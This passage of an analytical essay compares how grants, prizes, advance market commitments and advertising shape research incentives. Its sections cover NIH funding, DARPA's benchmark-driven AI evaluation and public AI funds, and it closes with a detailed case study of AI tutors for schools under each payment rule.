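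Panels have a further bias towards the familiar, because most average their scores. A proposal that three reviewers rate 7, 7 and 7 scores higher than one rated 10, 9 and 1, although two of the three thought the second was outstanding. Early-stage venture capital firms often let one enthusiastic partner back a company, and Azoulay and Li suggest that the NIH try something similar for its most ambitious grants. They also point to Alzheimer's disease, where the NIH concentrated for years on the theory that clumps of a protein called beta-amyloid cause it, at the expense of other explanations, while drugs based on the theory kept failing.

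### The price of a new subject

A funder who wants more work on a neglected problem can announce a grant for it, as the NIH does with requests for applications. Kyle Myers estimated how scientists' decisions to apply depend on the money offered and on how similar the request is to their earlier work. He accounted for competition because larger funds attract more rivals, and ignoring them would understate how much money influences scientists.

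Similarity to a request mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a request had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. According to the working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which is not a large change of subject, takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. A 10% increase in money moves a scientist's work by about 1%.

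Directed grants may still be worth their extra cost. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) concludes that they attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for that cost. According to slides from *The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2024), winners stay with the new direction and publish at least as much as scientists with open grants. It probably takes less money to move young researchers, because they have less invested in an old subject. Sustained support can also build a field in a way that no single grant could. In 1958 the NIH set up a review panel for genetics, which also ran symposia and wrote down the field's methods, and within 20 years applications had risen about tenfold.

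The same slides also describe research on extra money that some areas of medicine received through quirks in the NIH's funding rules. Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. A prize or an advance market commitment for one disease would not have paid for those patents.

### How a score became the goal of a field

US government funding led AI researchers to chase scores. Before the mid-1980s, DARPA often paid for language research without asking for deliverables. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered this as "patient money". At the time, they judged a demonstration by whether it amazed them. But the field had promised machine translation within a few years and failed, and government support had collapsed.

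DARPA adopted the common task method, in which everyone in a programme worked on the same dataset, used the same metric, and took regular tests on unseen data. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit the method to Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, and say that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. A sceptical official who knew nothing about speech could see an error rate fall from one year to the next.

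For speech recognition, the metric was the word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. A system that drops "no" from "the patient has no known allergies" makes one error in six words, or 17%, the same as a system that drops "the". The metric was still a good choice, because a system that gets most words right is more useful than one that doesn't, and nobody has found an easy way to cheat it on fresh recordings.

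The method changed what a grant rewarded. A grant in the four-activity model pays nothing for results, but a programme that scores its teams every year and decides whether to keep them does reward measured performance. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* reports one researcher's view that DARPA's attitude under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001, was "show me the metrics". Journals and conferences also came to expect evaluation. Church and Hestness recall that few language papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but most did a decade later. They don't want to go back to debates that the most senior person wins, but they worry that the literature is becoming a giant leaderboard with little room for explanation.

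DARPA's method also helped decide which kind of AI became dominant. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) links it to the shift from symbolic AI, in which people write the rules, to machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes a complaint by Koch and Peterson that the shift went too far. More data and computing power reliably raise the scores of deep learning models, the large neural networks behind today's chatbots. Researchers who need a record score to publish therefore refine those models, and several other approaches had faded by the mid-2010s. Those approaches may have faded anyway because deep learning worked better, but the scores alone can't settle that, since their value as a measure is in dispute.

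Some of the researchers interviewed blamed the same pressure for the lack of money for neural networks until about 2011, because those systems didn't do well on tests straight away. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research did support a small group under Geoffrey Hinton from 2004, and this long-term funding kept the research going. In 2012 a neural network from Hinton's laboratory won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, which convinced most of the field that the approach worked.

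### What researchers tell one another

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues analyzed 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19. They coded the text line by line and found 59 values. Those used most often to promote the work included performance, generalization and efficiency. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm.

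These papers are now old, and in 2020 NeurIPS began asking authors to consider the effects of their work on society. Highly cited papers are also an unrepresentative sample, since people often cite a paper because its method is useful for many purposes. But the finding fits newer criticism. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the race for top scores. They doubt that even the ARC puzzles, which Chollet intended to encourage new approaches, do more good than harm.

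Researchers usually have to tell public funders, but not conferences, whom their work will benefit. Funders and conferences therefore encourage different work, and evidence from medicine suggests that publication has more influence on research than funders' demands do. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared projects funded by the European Union and the NIH with the papers that followed. Strategic funding changed the project descriptions more than the published research. Calls for AI with social value may likewise change grant proposals more than the research itself.

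### Public money for AI now

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026, when it announced about 60 projects, it had grown to about £27 million. Grants suit this kind of work because a government can pay a mathematician to find out whether it is possible to prove that a system will behave safely in a catastrophe nobody has seen, even though it can't buy the proof itself.

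The fund invites people from fields such as complexity theory and cognitive science to take up the subject. Myers's results suggest that most of those who do will already work on something closely related, since even the largest grant is about what he found it costs to get one medical scientist to change research direction modestly for a year or so. Theorists may cost less to redirect because they have no lab animals or equipment to replace, and postdocs may cost less still.

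Some of the fund's money comes from AI companies, including OpenAI, and the source can matter. In a study that Howell summarizes, she and her colleagues followed researchers at 22 universities whose federal funding fell. Their chance of starting a high-tech company nearly halved and their chance of being an inventor on a patent doubled, partly because private funders replaced the public money and claimed rights over the results. A joint fund that requires open publication avoids most of this problem, though companies may still prefer questions whose answers won't slow them down.

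ARIA has committed £50 million to its hardware-testing laboratory, and the business department has added £20 million. IT Brief UK's *CommonAI wins GBP £16m grant for new AI inference lab* (2026) reports that the first £16 million went to CommonAI, a non-profit company that runs the laboratory and has ARIA as a member. The aim is to cut the cost of computing by a factor of 1,000. If hardware performance at a given price doubled every two years, that would take 20 years, so ARIA is asking for much faster progress than usual.

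Each supplier has to make a matching contribution of money or engineering. This screens out firms that don't believe in their own product, but it also favours firms that already have funds. The laboratory exists to check suppliers' performance claims and promises open benchmarks, but so far the public has mostly had to rely on the suppliers' own figures. For example, ARIA's site repeats Lumai's claim of 90% lower power consumption and 50 times the speed.

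Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million in pledges and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years for open data and tools in the public interest. Governments also grant computing time, through Britain's AI Research Resource and its American counterpart, a pilot that began in 2024. These grants help academics who could never afford to rent enough chips, but only with work that needs chips. A team building speech recognition for a language with few speakers may instead need money to send people out to record them.

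None of these programmes has had an evaluation like Howell's, and most are too young for one. They could prepare by keeping the scores of all applicants, including those they rejected. Sample size is a harder problem. By the rule of thumb used earlier for farm trials, detecting an improvement like Howell's, from 10% to 19%, takes about 245 funded projects and 245 unfunded ones. Sixty projects are too few, so several funders would have to pool their records. Issues in Science and Technology's *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* also suggests that counting only the winners' results would miss most of the benefit. For every patent by a firm with an Energy Department grant, other firms and inventors produced three more.

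The grants also don't pay anyone to use the results. A safety method that works can go unused because adopting it would slow a product launch. A funder could follow a successful grant with a promise to buy, much as Operation Warp Speed combined the two for Moderna.

### Proposals that software can write

Reviewers judge a plan by reading it, and AI can now write plausible plans cheaply. Howell was told that an application for a small-business grant could take one or two people two months. If each person costs $10,000 a month, an application costs $20,000 to $40,000. An average competition had 9.8 applicants and 1.7 awards of $150,000, or about $26,000 per applicant. Together, the applicants may have spent as much on writing as the government gave out.

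If AI cut the cost of an application to $3,000, applying would be worth the money until about 85 firms entered each competition. With three expert reviews for each application, the department would need 255 reviews per competition instead of about 29. Curl's bug bounty had the same problem, but its volunteers could check whether a reported flaw was real, while nobody can check a plan until someone has carried it out.

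Since September 2025, the NIH has limited each researcher to six applications a year and refused proposals that AI has substantially written, after one person submitted more than 40 in a single round. The limit is easy to enforce, but the ban is much harder to enforce and may not serve its purpose if AI helps a good scientist with poor English write a clearer proposal.

Funders could rely less on plans. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute asked scientists up for renewal for their five best papers and a short proposal, then questioned them in person, which is difficult to fake. A funder could also discard the weak applications and draw lots among the rest. This would lose little if reviewers can't rank those applications reliably, and it would provide the comparison group that evaluations need. Judging people by their record probably protects better against machine-written plans, but it works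 against newcomers, and the youngest firms gained most from the grants Howell studied.

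## One product under four payment rules: an AI tutor for schools

The examples so far have used different products for each payment rule, so some of the differences between the rules may come from the products. To separate the two, suppose that funders pay for the same product, an AI tutor for schools, under each of the four rules. Most of the tutor's social value lies in what pupils can do later without it, which researchers have measured in several trials.

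### Practice scores and exam scores

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran four 90-minute maths sessions for nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Their study, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with textbooks and notes only, with GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT, or with GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and gave hints but no answers. The scores below, out of 100, come from the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

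| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no detectable change) |

A funder who paid for practice scores would have paid extra for GPT Base, which harmed learning, and most of all for GPT Tutor, which did not change exam results. Asking the pupils would not have revealed the problem, because those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated their exam results.

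Both tutors ran on GPT-4, a model from March 2023 that is several generations old. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", the pupils' most common message, it was right only 51% of the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but that may not help much. The researchers concluded that pupils had used GPT Base as a crutch and that its errors were not the main problem, and a tutor that is always right is more tempting to use that way.

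Newer studies have similar findings. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares students' work on maths problems before and after ChatGPT appeared. Students began to finish word problems faster when unsupervised, and later did worse in supervised tests. Other things changed in those years, but students didn't speed up under supervision, so ChatGPT is the most likely cause. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some with AI and some without. AI raised scores on an unaided test, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. The students chose how to use it, so part of that difference may be due to the students themselves.

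AI tutors designed for teaching have done better. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial of one with 165 pupils in five British schools. Pupils using it did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. Human tutors checked every AI message, though, and passed 76.4% of them with almost no changes. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equal gains among paid adults preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Nobody in that study practised alone, so it can't show how much either kind of tutor added.

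### Minutes and return visits

A company that gave its tutor away and sold advertising would track how long students used it and how often they came back. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users it believes are under 18, and there seems to be no trial of an ad-funded school tutor, so this case rests mostly on reasoning.

The two metrics favour different products. Pupils finish faster when a chatbot gives them the answer, so a company that wants more minutes of use would withhold it to lengthen the session, which can look a lot like good teaching. A company that wants return visits might do better to give the answer, because a pupil who finished tonight's homework in five minutes has good reason to come back tomorrow. Under either metric, the company loses out when a pupil masters fractions and stops using the app, so it would add streaks, games and extra exercises.

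Time spent isn't always a bad sign. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-month Python course for high school students in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a real effort. Half got a fixed series of problems, and for the other half an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem from their attempts and their conversations with the chatbot. The students whose problems were chosen by the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI (a standard deviation is the typical spread of students' scores). The researchers' analysis suggests that the gain came through greater engagement. The results cover 770 of the original 1,047 students, leaving out those who dropped out or whom the researchers flagged for cheating.

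In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found that, among over 6,000 American middle-school pupils, those with an AI tutor spent longer on each question where they got help and attempted fewer questions. They did slightly better a week later, but only if the software had also made them master each step before moving on. Minutes went up in both versions, so a company that tracked minutes would have had little reason to prefer the one that improved results.

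Usage figures also overstate the product's benefit. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, randomly gave some English pupils four weeks of access to Medly, an AI tutor for science. The pupils with access scored 2.56 marks more out of 35 than those who revised in their usual way. Among the pupils with access, each extra question answered was associated with 0.18 more marks. Keen pupils answer more questions and would have done well anyway, so a sales team would mislead schools if it multiplied that figure out and promised 5.4 marks for 30 questions, about twice the average gain from access. The 2.56 is also uncertain, because 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the group with access.

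### A prize for test scores

The Global Learning XPRIZE came much closer to paying for learning. XPRIZE announced it in 2014, with $15 million for software that would let children teach themselves basic reading, writing and arithmetic within 15 months. According to XPRIZE (2019), 198 teams from 40 countries entered. Five finalists received $1 million each, and their software was tested with nearly 3,000 children in 170 Tanzanian villages, on tablets that Google donated. The remaining $10 million was for the software that taught the children most.

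XPRIZE's *Empowering children to take control of their own learning* describes a good plan for the test. The organizers would sort the villages into six similar groups, one for each finalist and one that would get no software until the end. Finalists could update their programs four times, but they could not contact the villages or try to find out which ones had their software. These rules prevented most of the tricks that contestants have used elsewhere.

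Before the test, 74% of the children had reportedly never attended school, and over 90% couldn't read a word of Swahili. XPRIZE reported that 15 months later the share who couldn't read a word had halved. It announced this figure without the result for the villages that had no software, where some children must have learned to read too, so the halving overstates the software's effect by an unknown amount.

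The judges couldn't tell which of the top two programs, Kitkit School and onebillion, was better, so they split the prize. This was the right decision. With roughly 500 children per finalist, the earlier rule of thumb for trials gives a smallest detectable difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, and the real limit was higher because children in the same village tend to learn alike. If the judges had picked one winner based on a smaller gap, luck would have partly decided who received the $10 million. XPRIZE's *Global Learning*, a later page about the prize, nevertheless credits Kitkit School with the highest gains.

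XPRIZE required all five finalists to release their programs under open-source licences. It explained that its other prizes had a market waiting for the winners, while this one aimed to help the poorest children on earth. An open licence lets anyone translate the software, but someone still has to pay for tablets and electricity. The finalists reportedly spent about $200 million between them. The average of $40 million each seems high for a field that included a university project, and XPRIZE gives no breakdown.

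Developments since the prize have been mostly encouraging, though the software spread in a different form from the one tested, which was for children learning without a school. The Audacious Project's *Imagine Worldwide* (2025) describes a charity of the same name that puts onebillion's program on solar-powered tablets in African primary schools, alongside ordinary teaching. The charity aims to reach more than 4 million pupils a year by 2030, with funding from philanthropists and governments. XPRIZE says onebillion now reaches 750,000 children in 17 countries. Its figure of 14 million for Kitkit School is doubtful, since the same page also gives that number for all the educational software made by Kitkit's developer, Enuma.

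In the first year of the expansion to 500 schools in Malawi, Imagine Worldwide (2024) found consistently positive but not always statistically significant results. AEA RCT Registry's *Last Mile Education Technology* (2026) describes a much larger trial. Researchers tested 5,394 pupils in 348 Malawian schools, then randomly chose 100 schools to schedule 150 minutes a week on the software and 25 to schedule up to 300. Most of the others continue as before. The trial should show whether more time on the software produces more learning, and whether any gains last when the government takes over from the charity. It runs until January 2028, more than thirteen years after the prize began.

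That timetable is the biggest problem for an AI prize. The finalists waited five years to learn who had won, and EdSurge's *The 5-Year, $15 Million Global Learning XPRIZE Competition Is Over* (2019) called that a lifetime, or maybe two, for a start-up. An AI tutor, like the farm advice service in the earlier example, can also change before its trial ends, as Harrison and colleagues point out. XPRIZE's four permitted updates were a reasonable compromise, but they meant that the score covered several versions of the software. *Toward Learning at Scale in Developing Countries* (2020), by McReynolds, Naderzad and colleagues, who worked with the finalist RoboTutor, describes several of their assumptions that failed in the villages and that a laboratory test would not have exposed.

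### Payment for each pupil who reaches a standard

Under an AMC, a government or donor would promise a fixed sum for every pupil who reached a learning standard, in any school that chose the tutor. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI, but Americans tried something similar with earlier teaching machines. In 1969 the schools of Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, hired a company called Dorsett Educational Systems and tied its pay to pupils' test gains. Scores rose, but an evaluator then found that the lessons had included questions from the test. In 1970–71 the federal Office of Economic Opportunity paid six companies in 18 school districts based on their pupils' results. In *Educational Performance Contracting* (1975), the economists Edward Gramlich and Patricia Koshel found that, on the whole, these pupils did no better than similar pupils in ordinary classes.

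A fixed payment per success also rewards a company for finding pupils who are already likely to pass. Suppose the donor pays $20 for each pupil who passes a reading test. In a strong school, 70 of 100 pupils would pass without the tutor and 75 pass with it. In a weak school, 20 of 100 would pass without it and 35 pass with it. The company earns $1,500 from the strong school and $700 from the weak one, so its sales staff will go to strong schools, even though the tutor helped three times as many pupils in the weak school.

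The donor could instead pay $100 for each pupil above the number who pass in a comparison group. The strong school would then bring in $500 on average and the weak one $1,500. But with 100 pupils in each group, chance typically moves each school's result by about 6 pupils, or $600, so a new company with three schools could easily go unpaid for good work. For a company with 100 weak schools, chance would shift the total by only about 4%. This rule is fairer, but it favours large suppliers and needs comparison schools every year.

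A pass mark also tempts a company to focus on pupils just below it. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach, in *Left Behind by Design* (2010), studied Chicago schools after officials began to judge them by the share of pupils who passed. Pupils in the middle of the range gained, but the weakest did not. A tutor like the one in Taipei already estimates how well each pupil knows the material, so a company could easily direct its efforts to those near passing. It has less reason to do so than a teacher with limited time, since an extra hour of a chatbot's time costs little. But its support staff and developers are scarce, and it would probably assign them to the pupils who could earn it the most money.

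Letting schools choose their tutor would help with some of this. A head teacher won't renew a tutor that pupils can't log in to, and logins and mobile devices were the clearest practical problems in the Medly trial. Schools will find it harder to tell whether pupils are learning more than they would have otherwise. The World Bank's *The future is Africa* notes that few AI products for education report any evidence. The pass mark therefore has to test for this, using questions pupils haven't practised, because the modest gains that Oreopoulos and colleagues found were concentrated in material the pupils had practised.

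The Center for Global Development asks whether contracts based on benchmarks would let governments switch suppliers as AI improves, or whether benchmarks change too fast and governments should instead reward companies for their ability to keep improving. For a tutor, an annual exam that students take without AI is probably a stable enough benchmark, because schools still want children to read and do fractions even as AI models change.

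### A reviewed research plan

Grant funders judge a tutor before it exists. On its *AI + Learning Impact Grants* page, the Stanford Accelerator for Learning asks applicants for its learning grants to outline the research, the measurable outcomes, any ethical concerns and, "if appropriate", comparison groups. Reviewers then invite 8 to 10 teams to write full proposals. This process favours designs that follow accepted theories of learning and serve pupils whom the market neglects. Grants can also pay for things no school would buy, such as the openly shared datasets, models and benchmarks in a four-year, $26 million programme led by Digital Promise, an American education non-profit. These could make results cheaper to check under every other payment rule.

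With a grant, the likely failure is that a good plan produces a tutor that nobody uses or tests properly. Digital Promise's *Apply Now for the K-12 AI Infrastructure Program's First Grant Cycle* (2026) offered $50,000 to $250,000 for 6 to 12 months of work. To detect an effect the size of Taipei's, a simple trial needs about 1,400 pupils. The largest grant would come to about $176 a pupil to cover everything, including building the tool, and the smallest to $35. Adjusting for earlier scores reduces the number of pupils needed, but few projects on this scale could both build a tutor and show that it works.

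Giving teachers freedom may be valuable in itself. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial with 7,200 students in which researchers encouraged university instructors to build whatever AI tools they thought would help their own classes. This raised results in supervised exams. The study didn't compare funding methods, but the instructors, much like grant holders, had a goal and no fixed specification.

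The British government has chosen push funding and involved schools from the start. It invited companies to develop AI tutors with teachers. According to its press release, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, up to eight companies are to begin testing in schools in summer 2026, and the tools might eventually support 450,000 pupils a year. Under the Department for Education's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, suppliers keep the rights to their prototypes, and the department shares the insights and quality standards with other organizations. XPRIZE's open licences gave the public more, but a company with a product to sell is more likely to accept the British terms.

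### The four rules side by side

In the table, E marks cells based on evidence and R marks cells based on reasoning. The evidence for distortion under an AMC comes from teaching companies and schools that worked under similar rules before AI tutors existed. The advertising column is the least certain.

| | Advertising | Prize | AMC | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Minutes and return visits (R) | Test-score gain in a field trial (E) | Pupils who reach a standard in schools that chose the tutor (R) | Quality of a research plan (E) |
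| Who judges | Advertisers, and pupils by coming back (R) | An independent panel with trial data (E) | Schools, then an outside examiner (R) | Expert reviewers (E) |
| When payment comes | Soon after each view or click (R) | At the end, five years after the launch of the XPRIZE (E) | Every year, after the exam (R) | Before the result (E) |
| Likely distortion | Stretched sessions, quick answers, pupils who never finish (R) | Software built for the trial's conditions, not for later use (R) | Easy pupils, pupils near the pass mark, teaching to the test (E) | Persuasive plans and tools that nobody adopts (R) |
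| Cost of checking | Almost nothing for clicks, a separate trial for learning (R) | High, but paid once: 15 months and nearly 3,000 children (E) | An exam every year, plus comparison schools if pay depends on gains (R) | Low for the plan, a separate trial for learning (R) |
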